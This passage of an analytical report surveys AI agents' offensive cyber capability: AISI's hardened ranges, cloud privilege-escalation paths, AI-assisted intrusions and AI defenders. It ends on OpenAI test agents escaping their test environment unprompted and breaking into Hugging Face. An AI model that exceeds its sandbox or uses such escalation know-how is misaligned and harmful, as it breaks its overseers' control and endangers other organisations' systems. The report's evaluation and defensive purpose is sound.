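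Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI can't say by how much, because its test has too few long tasks to measure the models' limits. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the low token limit, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. The human times are also inexact, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

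A model's time horizon on separate tasks doesn't translate directly into a score on a simulated network. The steps of The Last Ones average about 38 minutes of expert work, so a model with a 38-minute horizon might be expected to complete a typical step 80% of the time, but it has to complete all 32 steps to take over the network.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose every step is equally hard and success at one step does not affect success at the next. If the agent succeeds at each try with probability $p$ and gets up to $k$ tries per step, it completes all 32 steps with probability $(1-(1-p)^k)^{32}$.

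| Success per try | Tries allowed per step | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0.08% |
| 95% | 1 | 19% |
| 99% | 1 | 72% |
| 80% | 3 | 77% |

Under these assumptions, an agent that gets 95% of steps right still fails four attacks out of five. Completing 30% of attacks requires 96.3% reliability per step, and completing 60% requires 98.4%. A model that doubles its success rate from 30% to 60% may therefore only have cut its error rate per step from about 4% to 2%.

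Retries matter even more. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time has almost no chance of finishing if its first mistake ends the attack. With three tries per step, it does better than an agent that is right 99% of the time but gets only one try. The retries add little work, since a successful run takes about 39 tries on average instead of 32. This helps explain why larger token budgets raise scores, and why an agent that notices a failed step and tries again is much more dangerous than you would expect from its error rate.

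The results from The Last Ones, however, show that the assumptions don't hold. If Mythos Preview had been 96.3% reliable at every step, its unsuccessful runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average, but they stopped after about 18. It must have been more reliable than that in the early steps and less reliable in the later ones, which fits AISI's estimate that the later steps take humans longer.

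*RangeFactory* (2026) provides broader evidence from tests on 1,148 practice networks, which its system built automatically from known vulnerabilities. The networks contained 287 different attack chains. Agents were much better at gaining the first foothold than at continuing from it. The chains were simple, with each machine leading to the next through a published software flaw, so a confusing mixture of passwords and permissions can't explain the drop.

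Uneven difficulty matters because one hard step can stop an agent that is good at all the others. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time at each of 31 steps and 10% of the time at one more has a 7% chance of finishing all 32. Its average success rate per step is 96%, which would give it a 29% chance of finishing if every step were equally hard.

Retries can also fail together, whereas the 77% in the table assumes they are independent. If the agent doesn't know the technique a step requires, its third try is no more likely to work than its first. GPT-5.5 showed this pattern when it kept missing the same targets on the networks of Liu and colleagues. A mistake can also crash a service or lock an account that the agent needs later. In other cases, earlier progress makes later steps easier. A password found on one machine may open several others, and an agent that has worked out how a company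 names and organises its systems will find the next one more easily.

### What the range leaves out

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI says this makes its ranges easier targets than real networks, and that it can't say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It concludes that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders.

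The missing alarms matter most for retries, which use tokens but carry no other penalty on The Last Ones. If each try in a monitored network had a 2% chance of setting off an alarm that someone acted on, 39 tries would have about a 55% chance of setting off at least one. An agent could try less often to stay hidden, but it would then lose much of the benefit of retrying. Ghanem had said that an agent's ability to avoid monitoring was probably the first thing he would want to check.

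The range's designers also planted a route to full control, so the attack is always possible. A real company's network may have no such route, or one so obscure that no agent would find it within the budget. The range has only about 20 machines, so an agent has far less to search than on the 8,000-machine university network that Lin and colleagues used.

In some respects, the range is harder to attack than a real company. It has no employees for an intruder to deceive, and Ghanem said in 2025 that AISI's ranges didn't test whether a model could use people inside the network to get further. It also has a fixed sequence of steps, so an agent that can't complete one of them is stuck, whereas a large company usually has several paths to its most important accounts.

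## How well do agents chain access across cloud and hybrid systems?

The Last Ones and GOAD imitate networks that a company runs itself. Most large companies also rent servers, storage and databases from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, where an intruder moves somewhat differently.

### How access works in the cloud

On a company's own network, an intruder normally needs both a network route to a system and an identity that the system accepts. In the cloud, the identity is often enough, because the provider's control interface usually accepts requests from anywhere on the internet if they carry a valid credential. Administrators use this interface to create servers, read storage and change permissions. Policies, which list the actions each user or role may take on each resource, mostly determine what the sender of a request is allowed to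 do.

An intruder on a web server can copy a customer database, even with no network connection between the two, if the server's role includes permission to copy any database in the account. The intruder asks the cloud provider to make the copy, so no traffic passes between the server and the database for a firewall to block. A single over-broad role can link dozens of systems this way.

The provider gives the server a temporary credential for its role instead of a permanent password. The credential typically expires within hours, which limits the value of a stolen copy, but an intruder who still controls the server can get a new one.

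Some permissions also let an account gain others. Suppose an account can only list storage folders and edit one small program. If the program runs with administrator rights, the account can use it to do anything an administrator can. The account's policy looks harmless, and an auditor would see the problem only by also checking the program's role.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that these features suit agents. An agent can do everything through structured requests, so it avoids the graphical interfaces that agents struggled with on the university network Lin and colleagues used. It can often get a list of resources and permissions from the provider instead of discovering them machine by machine. Once it has valid credentials, its requests look like those of a legitimate user.

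### What joins the cloud to a company's own servers

The accounts that a hybrid company copies from Active Directory to the cloud are one link between the two systems. An intruder may want the shared passwords and also the server that does the copying, because that server needs rights on both systems.

Deployment pipelines also connect code-hosting services to cloud systems. A pipeline automatically builds developers' code and installs it on live systems. It needs permission to change those systems, and anyone who can alter what the pipeline runs can use that permission. Many pipelines hold no cloud password because the cloud provider trusts the code-hosting service to confirm their identity. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes an attacker who used agents to get from a stolen code-hosting login into a victim's cloud by abusing this trust.

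Companies also store secrets, such as passwords and keys, where programs can read them. A cloud secret store may hold the key to a server in the company's own building, and a settings file on that server may hold a cloud key, so an intruder can move in either direction between the cloud and the company's own servers.

### AISI's attack on its own platform

Most tests use targets with planted weaknesses, but AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test of the institute's own AWS research platform, which its engineers had tried to make secure. AISI's staff spent two weeks using several frontier models against a staging copy, which is used for trying out changes. The copy held no real data, but its defences were identical to the live platform's, and AISI says the findings applied equally to both.

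The exercise assumed that the attacker had already gained a foothold. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's command-line access to a developer's virtual machine and tried to cross permission boundaries, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

Of the three ways AISI's staff used the models, the easiest to set up was having a commercial coding agent review the platform's source code. This produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but many described deliberate design choices or problems that other code already prevented. Only experienced engineers could tell which reports described real problems, so this method ended up taking the most staff time.

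In the second method, an agent worked on its own in the staging copy, with instructions to reach information that a researcher shouldn't be able to read. In the third, a security researcher worked with the model, approving each action and following the best leads by hand.

Between them, the models found mistakes in access control and infrastructure settings, ways to gain higher privileges, and weaknesses in the software supply chain. One previously unknown misconfiguration let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI has fixed the critical flaws.

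Both the autonomous agent and the supervised model found a subtle mistake in how the platform isolated its users. Exploiting it took five independent steps and let an ordinary user reach other users' workloads and data without those users doing anything. AISI didn't publish the steps. Its engineers could follow the attack path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

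The agent followed this path, raising its own privileges and reaching data it had no permission to access. This is good evidence that agents can chain access in a real cloud configuration. It is more convincing than a high score on a practice network because the configuration had no planted weaknesses.

One model found the path for less than £150 in tokens. AISI gives no success rate, so this may have been a lucky attempt. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, so the total token cost of finding the path was below that even if every other attempt failed. Neither figure includes staff time, which was probably the larger expense.

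AISI reports that all the models found something worth fixing, that different models suited different methods, and that the most capable ones chained several flaws together to move laterally. It doesn't name the models or give scores, so readers can't tell from the study which model was best or how quickly this ability has improved.

AISI's basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud account and runs sensors on its machines, flagged unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other identities.

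### Finding a path without using it

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026 by Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a parallel exercise in which teams from across government used frontier models to look for weaknesses in public source code. The exercise ran as weekly hackathons over a month and did not involve attacking running systems. The centre is a partnership between the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and AISI's specialists helped with the exercise.

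The teams spent £13,000 on tokens and made 407 findings in nine organisations, or about £32 per finding. The cost per new finding was somewhat higher, because the total includes weaknesses that departments already knew about and had mitigated. Some findings were critical, and could have let an attacker get past a login, read private data or run code on a government service. The departments fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

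The teams built different systems around the models. One ran each code repository through six stages, each challenging the one before. In one case the agent downgraded a finding after confirming that a backup mechanism was in place. Another team ran conventional scanners first and had the model combine their results into possible attack paths. The centre says the models could trace weaknesses across the boundaries between services, which traditional scanners can't do.

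One finding concerned the deployment pipeline for an important digital service. An outsider could have made an old automated workflow run code on the build machine, because the usual checks on strangers' contributions did not cover that route. The build machine held access tokens, and the centre says an attacker might have used them to tamper with the code repository and obtain more secrets. Nobody took those steps, so the case shows that models can find a way into a pipeline, but not that an agent could have continued into the cloud.

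The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concludes that when people scan code with AI, the choice of model matters less than how they use it. AISI's study suggests that this may not hold for attacks. Every model in the study found flaws, but AISI credits only the most capable with chaining them together.

### Tests in purpose-built clouds

In April 2026, Unit 42 published a demonstration of Zealot, a group of agents that attacked a deliberately vulnerable Google Cloud environment. A supervising agent chose each move and assigned it to one of three specialist agents, which handled networks, web applications and cloud permissions. Only the supervisor had access to everything the group had found. Deng and colleagues had identified that an agent loses track of a credential as its record fills up, a weakness this design addresses.

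Zealot started on a virtual machine inside the cloud. Its only instruction was to take sensitive data from a database service. It discovered a connected network and found a web application there with a flaw that let outsiders send requests through its server. Zealot used the flaw to cross the network boundary and obtain the server's temporary credential. The credential belonged to an overly broad role that couldn't read the data directly but could copy it elsewhere and change permissions on the copy, so Zealot gave itself access to the copy.

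The attack took two to three minutes, according to daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*. That is probably the time of a successful run, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical attempt would take. Unit 42 says people had to step in several times when agents got stuck in loops, for example when the network specialist spent a long time on an address that a person could see was irrelevant. It doesn't report how many runs succeeded or which models it used. Zealot did carry out the whole path, but with planted weaknesses and an unknown amount of human help, so it is weaker evidence than AISI's study. Palo Alto Networks sells products to stop such attacks and advertises them in the same article.

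*Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena*, from the cloud security company Wiz, describes a broader test of 257 challenges, including multi-step attacks on misconfigured systems in AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes (software for running programs across many machines). To pass a cloud challenge, the agent must capture a hidden marker rather than just describe an attack path. Wiz tested 25 combinations of four harnesses and eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken.

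Cloud challenges are a small part of the total. Of the 257 challenges, 176 involve spotting known kinds of vulnerability in source code, and the other 81 cover four subjects, including the cloud. Wiz also counts the best of three attempts, which raises scores considerably. The main result is again about harnesses. The same model did much better in some than in others, and no combination of model and harness was best at everything.

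### Real cloud intrusions

Sysdig, which sells cloud monitoring, has published detailed accounts of intrusions in which it believes attackers used AI. The company benefits if customers fear fast, automated attacks, so its timings and lists of compromised accounts are more dependable than its conclusions about who or what controlled the attacks.

The earlier of two well-documented cases took place on 28 November 2025. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker found valid AWS credentials in storage that the victim had left open to the public. The account had modest-looking permissions to view most resources and edit certain automated programs. One of those programs ran with administrator rights, and the attacker changed it to gain control of an administrator's account.

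The eight minutes in the title run from the theft of the credentials to the successful escalation, including the search for an administrator. The speed was more notable than the method, because the escalation technique was not new. The escalation took three tries, and the first targeted an account that had "admin" in its name but no administrator rights.

The attacker used 11 distinct identities, made up of six roles and five user accounts, including one it had created. Brucato and Clark report 19 because they count each of the 14 role sessions separately. The attacker also tried to enter the account that manages the victim's whole organisation, but failed because the role it requested did not exist there.

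The signs that the attacker used AI were indirect. The code had thorough comments and error handling, and it appeared very quickly. One script referred to a code repository that doesn't exist, and the attacker tried to enter accounts using made-up account numbers, such as a run of ascending digits. One session had "claude" in its name. These signs make it likely that a language model wrote the code. They don't show whether an agent or a person chose the steps, since a person could have pasted in the model's code and run it without checking.

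The second case, from 10 May 2026, has stronger evidence that an agent was involved. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an attacker who broke into an internet-facing data analysis tool through a known flaw and found two cloud credentials on the machine running it. The attacker used them to take a login key from the victim's cloud secret store, then used the key to enter a private network through a relay machine and copy an internal database.

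Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the timeline in the same article covers about 69 minutes. The attacker found the cloud credentials roughly an hour before first using them. From that first use, the attacker took just under six minutes to copy the database, spending less than two of those minutes on the relay machine.

Clark offers four reasons for thinking that an agent ran this last part:

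- The attacker guessed the names of database tables without having seen any evidence of what the database was for.
- A planning note in Chinese, meaning roughly "see what else we can do", appeared among the commands.
- The commands limited and divided up their output in ways that suit a program reading it more than a person.
- The attacker took passwords and names from one command's output and used them in the next.

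Clark concedes that a careful human programmer might do some of these things, but an agent is the best explanation for all of them together at that speed. This evidence doesn't cover the first part of the attack, however, and a person could have moved the credentials from one tool to another during the hour-long gap.

| Case | Starting access | Furthest access | Time | Who chose the steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
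| AISI's staging platform | A researcher's login | Other users' data | Not given | An agent alone in one method, with a person in another |
| Unit 42's Zealot | A virtual machine | A protected dataset | 2–3 minutes | Agents, with occasional human help |
| Sysdig, November 2025 | Credentials left in public storage | Administrator of one AWS account | 8 minutes | Unclear |
| Sysdig, May 2026 | A flaw in an internet-facing tool | An internal database | About 69 minutes | Probably an agent in the last six minutes |

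Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* describes a later intrusion, in May, in which an agent broke out of a container, an isolated space for running one program, and reached Kubernetes credentials. CyberScoop reports on a June extortion attack in which an agent did much of the work, including the lateral movement. OpenAI's test agents gained cloud and Kubernetes access at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

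Some attacks took days. Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, reports that a lone attacker took 72 hours to carry out a cloud attack that would otherwise have taken weeks. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an intrusion that involved eight identities in four AWS accounts over 16 days. That figure covers the whole intrusion, and the attacker may have been inactive for much of that time, so it is not comparable to the eight-minute figure, which measures the time to one escalation.

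These cases can't show how often attacks succeed either. Investigators study the attacks that made some progress, or at least left enough traces, and nobody knows how many attempts with the same tools failed at the first step.

### Has anyone tested a complete crossing?

No public evaluation appears to test an agent on the full path from a company's own network to control of its cloud, or the reverse. An obscure one could exist, but the well-known tests don't cross between the two. Dos Santos's tests and those in Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which ranked 18 models in August, ended with control of Windows domains. Unit 42 and AISI started their agents inside the cloud.

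One reason may be that such a test is difficult to build. Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg (2026), in *Open Security Benchmark*, note that real company environments are private and combine products from many vendors, and that no public test lets agents investigate one from end to end. To fill the gap, they built synthetic companies with accounts spread across cloud services, identity providers and office software. Their benchmark is for defensive agents, which answer questions about the company's security but can't change anything. A similar read-only test could show whether an agent can find a way to cross from one system to another, but not whether it could carry out the crossing.

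In separate tests, agents have taken over Windows domains, and they have escalated privileges and moved between users in the cloud. A complete attack would require both, plus moving between the domain and the cloud, and nobody has measured how often agents manage that.

Crossing between systems could well be the hardest part, because an agent has to notice, perhaps many steps later, that something it found in one system is useful in another. Deng and colleagues found that agents often lost credentials this way, and none of the agents Liu and colleagues tested completed the path that required searching a company wiki for credentials. Those failures came from older models, and a harness that keeps a list of credentials, as Zealot's does, should prevent some of them.

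The May 2026 intrusion comes closest to a counterexample. The attacker went from one machine to the cloud's secret store and from there into a private network, passing through two joins. Clark doesn't say that the private network was on the company's own premises, and a person may have made the first move. But the second move used the same kind of stored key that links many companies' clouds to their own servers, and an agent probably made that move within minutes. Current agents could probably complete a crossing in a company that leaves such keys within reach. It is still unknown how often they would succeed, or whether they could cross through synchronised accounts, which none of these tests or cases involved.

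## Do hardened and defended networks stop agents?

Most of the test networks so far had weak security settings and nobody watching them. Test designers can make a network harder to attack by hardening it or by adding defenders. Hardening means configuring the network strictly in advance, for example by closing unneeded services and limiting where administrators may log in. Defenders are people or software that watch for intruders and respond by cutting off a machine or changing a stolen password. Unlike hardening, defenders help only if they notice the attack in time. A network can have either protection without the other, and agents have performed very differently against the two.

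### How AISI built Zero Energy

Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI published its results on 1 December 2026. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). SpecterOps helped build the range and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

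Zero Energy has three Active Directory forests: one for corporate work, one for managing systems, and one for research and development, which held the target. Each forest is a separate installation of Active Directory with its own top-level administrators, so controlling one doesn't automatically give an attacker control of another.

Several other controls protect the credentials an intruder would need to cross between the forests. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated workstation, so they don't leave powerful credentials on ordinary office machines. The network signs or encrypts internal traffic, which makes the traffic hard for an intruder to alter or read. Staff use single sign-on, and endpoint protection tries to block malicious programs automatically.

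Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route to its target, so until an agent found a route, a failed run could have meant that none existed.

Each agent started on an attack machine that could connect to the network but had no login for any of the domains. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove it by recovering the password hash of that domain's built-in administrator account. AISI gave it no guidance beyond this objective.

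### Two models solved it every time

AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but that is still far above Mythos Preview's 3 in 10 in April on a much easier network.

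Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long, about 15 hours. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the range, although, as Thesis9 points out, building a test and passing it are different tasks. AISI published no time for a human attacker on this range, so it is unclear whether 15 hours is fast or slow for a professional.

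The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI allows per run on The Last Ones, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the success.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first on AISI's chart for The Last Ones, having nearly completed that range, yet it never solved Zero Energy. So hardening stopped the model that was best at taking over a weakly defended network, although AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. But hardening didn't stop agents for long. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra about four months later, on 17 November.

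AISI was most struck by the Astra models' "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. When a hardened service resisted them, the models formed and tested hypotheses about how it behaved, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz reports that they drew on protocol analysis, operating system internals, and cryptography.

Much of ordinary security consists of removing weaknesses that somebody has already described. This stops an agent that only knows those weaknesses, but an agent that can do research can try other attacks, although they take more hours and tokens.

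None of Zero Energy's controls stopped either Astra model, so completion counts can't show which controls slowed the agents most. A company can't use these scores to decide which controls to buy first.

### What the range lacked

Zero Energy had no security staff or AI system to respond to alerts, so an agent could set off alarms for 15 hours without a response. Its endpoint protection could still block a program automatically. The result is therefore evidence about hardening alone, and it can't show whether a model could stay hidden, keep its access, or do damage on a live network.

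The hardening was incomplete too. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they worked badly on machines running inside virtual machines. Credential Guard, one of the controls aimed most directly at lateral movement, isolates stored login secrets from the rest of the operating system so an intruder with administrator rights on a machine can't simply read them. The systems also lacked software fixes issued from September 2026 onwards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, so the missing fixes matter more than they would have a year earlier.

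The most important flaw was a mistake in the router's settings, which let the agents reach protected internal services and the domain controllers directly, without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The agents still had to obtain logins, but AISI accepts that they effectively started from a position of assumed breach, as if they were already inside the network. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that agents can obtain administrator credentials on a carefully configured Windows network, but weak evidence about whether they can get through its outer boundary. In the next version, AISI plans to test agents starting outside the network and agents starting inside it separately.

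One could take the router mistake as a reason to dismiss the result. I doubt many companies could do so comfortably.

 AISI spent five months on this network, with outside specialists and a government agency helping, and an error of this kind still got through.

The range differs from most companies' networks in other ways. Like The Last Ones, it is small and has no real users to deceive. It runs entirely on its own servers with no cloud identity service, which AISI describes as unusual today. It also has none of the forgotten old systems that companies accumulate. AISI treats the scores as a lower bound because a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could raise them.

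AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as in its earlier tests. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on high-risk security work and keeps a more permissive version for approved security users, whom it monitors. If open-weight models continue to lag by as much as AISI measured in July, one would match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027, although AISI warned against such projections.

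### Was Zero Energy really a hardened target?

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical", its highest level, if the model meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and build working zero-day exploits of all severities in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical, and AISI says its results support the rating, particularly on the second condition.

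Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more reserved about the older of the two Astra models. Irregular, which evaluates the security risks of AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Yet the same model solved Zero Energy in all 11 of its completed runs.

Both findings can be true. Zero Energy was not fully hardened, since it had missing fixes, a disabled credential protection and a misconfigured router, and Irregular may have meant a different kind of target. Together, the findings suggest that the Astra models can beat a network that is better protected than many real ones, but that a network whose controls all work might still stop them.

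Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier*, the August 2026 index that ranked 18 models, also used a defended Active Directory network. The ranking changed when the firm added a harness, which is consistent with the academic tests and Wiz's. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in customers taking the threat seriously.

### What the NCSC advised

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, by Peter Haigh, appeared on the same day as AISI's results and says that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency wants organisations to reassess their cyber risk, expose fewer systems to the internet, and install security fixes within hours. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test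 in five hours*, also reports a call to reassess resilience now.

Exposing fewer systems makes it harder for an intruder to gain a foothold, but does little to stop one who already has it, as the agents on Zero Energy effectively did. Fast patching helps both before and after an intruder gets in. It would not by itself stop an agent that can find unknown vulnerabilities, but it would leave that agent with only slow and expensive options.

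A week earlier, the NCSC had said that AI is not making established security practice obsolete, but leaves organisations that neglect the basics less margin for error (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and none of the weaknesses involved were new.

The two messages are consistent because they concern attackers with different models. The NCSC attributes the falling cost of current attacks largely to freely available attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Basic defenses still work against those attackers. Zero Energy shows what the strongest models can do with their safeguards off, which is a reason to prepare but weak evidence about the attacks a company will face this month.

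### Adding defenders who respond

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, April 2026) tested the effect of AI defenders, which Zero Energy left out. It ran an attacking agent against practice networks, first with no defenders and then with AI agents defending the same networks. It reports that attackers succeeded in 41–100% of cases on the undefended networks and 0–55% on the defended ones.

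Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in all the defended tests. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller one that an organisation can run on its own hardware. The defender had the network layout and administrator credentials for the machines it protected, while the attacker had to discover everything for itself.

The simpler tests had hidden markers to capture and a 60-minute limit, and used two networks from MHBench, an open collection of practice networks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared three ways of placing the defenders.

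| Defence | Markers captured, 6-machine network | Markers captured, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one important machine | 4 of 6 | 18–21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent with administrator rights on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending a single machine achieved little because the attacker had other, equivalent ways in. On the small network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker entered through another with the same flaw. On the large network, nine other web servers remained open. A defender placed on a database made no difference because the attacker never reached the database zone.

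Defense worked completely when it covered every machine. The single defender with rights on every machine cost only $1.31 to $6.41 a session and did equally well with either model.

On the large network, the defenders made every server refuse connections by default. This left all of them unreachable, which would make a web server useless to customers. The scoring counted only captured markers, not whether the company could still do business. The zeros also resulted more from hardening than from response. On the small network, the central defender had locked down all six machines within three minutes, while an unopposed attacker needed 29 minutes to capture its first marker. These tests show that an AI can harden a neglected network very quickly, but not how well it would fight an intruder on a network that has to stay open.

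### The passwords in the monitoring system

Two larger exercises, supplied by the training company CYBER RANGES, come closer to that. In these, the defender had a 30-minute head start, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted the machines the attacker fully controlled.

| Network | Defender | Time | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One enterprise | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| One enterprise | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
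| One enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two linked organisations | None | About 48 h over several sessions | 16, including one outside the original 15 |
| Two linked organisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two linked organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

The enterprise network had seven segments and a central monitoring system. When nobody was defending the network, the attacker took over the domain without exploiting any software flaws. Every step relied on default or reused passwords and on legitimate administrative tools, so patching would not have stopped the attack.

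When Claude Opus 4.6 defended the network, it did much of what a competent security team would do. It changed every password in the domain, removed a user from the domain administrators group, and blocked the attacker's address after detecting thousands of failed logins. But it left the default credentials on the monitoring system. The attacker used them to log in and search the system's records, where it found a command the defender had run to change a domain administrator's password. The command contained the new password, which the attacker used to take control of the domain.

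The defender had replaced the stolen credentials but left the new ones unprotected. When alias2-mini was defending, it also left credentials exposed. It never changed the domain passwords, and the attacker found an administrator's credentials in the monitoring data, which was open to anyone who could connect to it.

A monitoring system is an attractive target because it collects records from every machine, and those records can contain secrets. Its response tools can often also run commands on the machines they watch, so that defenders can investigate quickly. An intruder who controls such a tool can reach all of those machines. In both defended runs on the enterprise network, the attacker used the monitoring tools to attack the machines they protected. Adding monitoring without securing it can therefore shorten an attacker's path.

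The best defence also depended on monitoring. On the network of two linked organisations, the Opus 4.6 defender spotted the attacker through the monitoring system's alerts after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying unsuccessfully to get around the block.

Quick detection did not protect the network by itself. On the enterprise network, alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with roughly two hours for Opus 4.6, but still lost as many machines as an undefended network. It left the default passwords in place and locked itself out of its own machine after four hours.

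### How much did the defenders help?

Hardened and defended networks stop agents less than the headline figures suggest. The 41% at the bottom of the static range is a total across eight MHBench networks, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues defended only two of those. The 55% at the top of the defended range comes from the enterprise network, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11. That range leaves out the weaker defences. Attackers captured 60–70% of the markers on the large network when only one machine had a guard, and alias2-mini's defence of the enterprise network saved nothing.

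The comparison on the two linked organisations is also uneven. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions, and it took only three machines in the first, which lasted just over four hours. The defended runs ended after about five and seven hours because the attacker had stopped making progress. These results suggest that defence cut the number of machines taken from three to none over a similar period. In alias2-mini's case, the defender may have contributed little even to that reduction, because it had put its firewall rules on the wrong machine. Strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, which were already in place, provided most of the protection.

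Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran each combination of large network and defender only once, and agents vary a good deal between runs. The researchers work for CYBER RANGES and for Alias Robotics, the maker of alias2-mini, and both companies gain if AI defenders and more elaborate ranges look worthwhile. They do, however, report the small model's failures in detail.

The pattern on the enterprise network still holds. Changing the passwords forced the attacker to search for new ones, which tripled the time it took to win. The extra time mainly helps defenders who are watching, so hardening and response do more together than either does alone.

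Faster attacks are more likely to succeed, even when defenders are just as good at detecting them, because defenders have less time to respond. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. An attack lasting $t$ hours would then succeed with probability $0.95^t$. That is about 11% at GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy of 42.6 hours, 45% at GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours, and 76% at the fastest run's 5.3 hours.

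An agent's chance of being caught depends on how much suspicious activity it causes as well as on how long it takes. An agent that makes the same number of failed attempts in fewer hours may be just as easy to spot, provided that someone can react quickly enough. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored 52% on evading defences, against 51% for Sol. If that holds more widely, the newest models have become much better at breaking hardened systems without becoming better at hiding. These scores come from one set of tasks, though, and a score of 52% can't be converted into a chance of getting past a particular company's security team.

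No public test appears to have put a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra against a hardened network with defenders who respond. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to stay balanced, because both can use better models as they arrive. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, is less hopeful. According to Martin, he argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that automated defences would struggle to keep pace.

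The AI defenders' behaviour gives some support to Chismon's view. One of the Opus 4.6 defenders on MHBench cut off both the server it was guarding and itself. An attacker whose agent makes that kind of mistake loses an afternoon and a few dollars in tokens, but a company that gives a defending agent administrator rights over every machine could lose the use of all of them.

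## What happened when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face?

The most fully documented case of agents moving through real companies' systems also began as a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. Without being told to, they got out of their test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

OpenAI's technical report gives times to the minute, and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* reconstructs 17,613 of the agents' actions. OpenAI has an interest in showing that it has fixed the causes, and Hugging Face has an interest in showing that it responded well. But the companies investigated separately at first and found the same stolen credentials, so the main sequence of events is reliable. Three outside researchers also studied the agents' own records.

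### A test with the safeguards reduced

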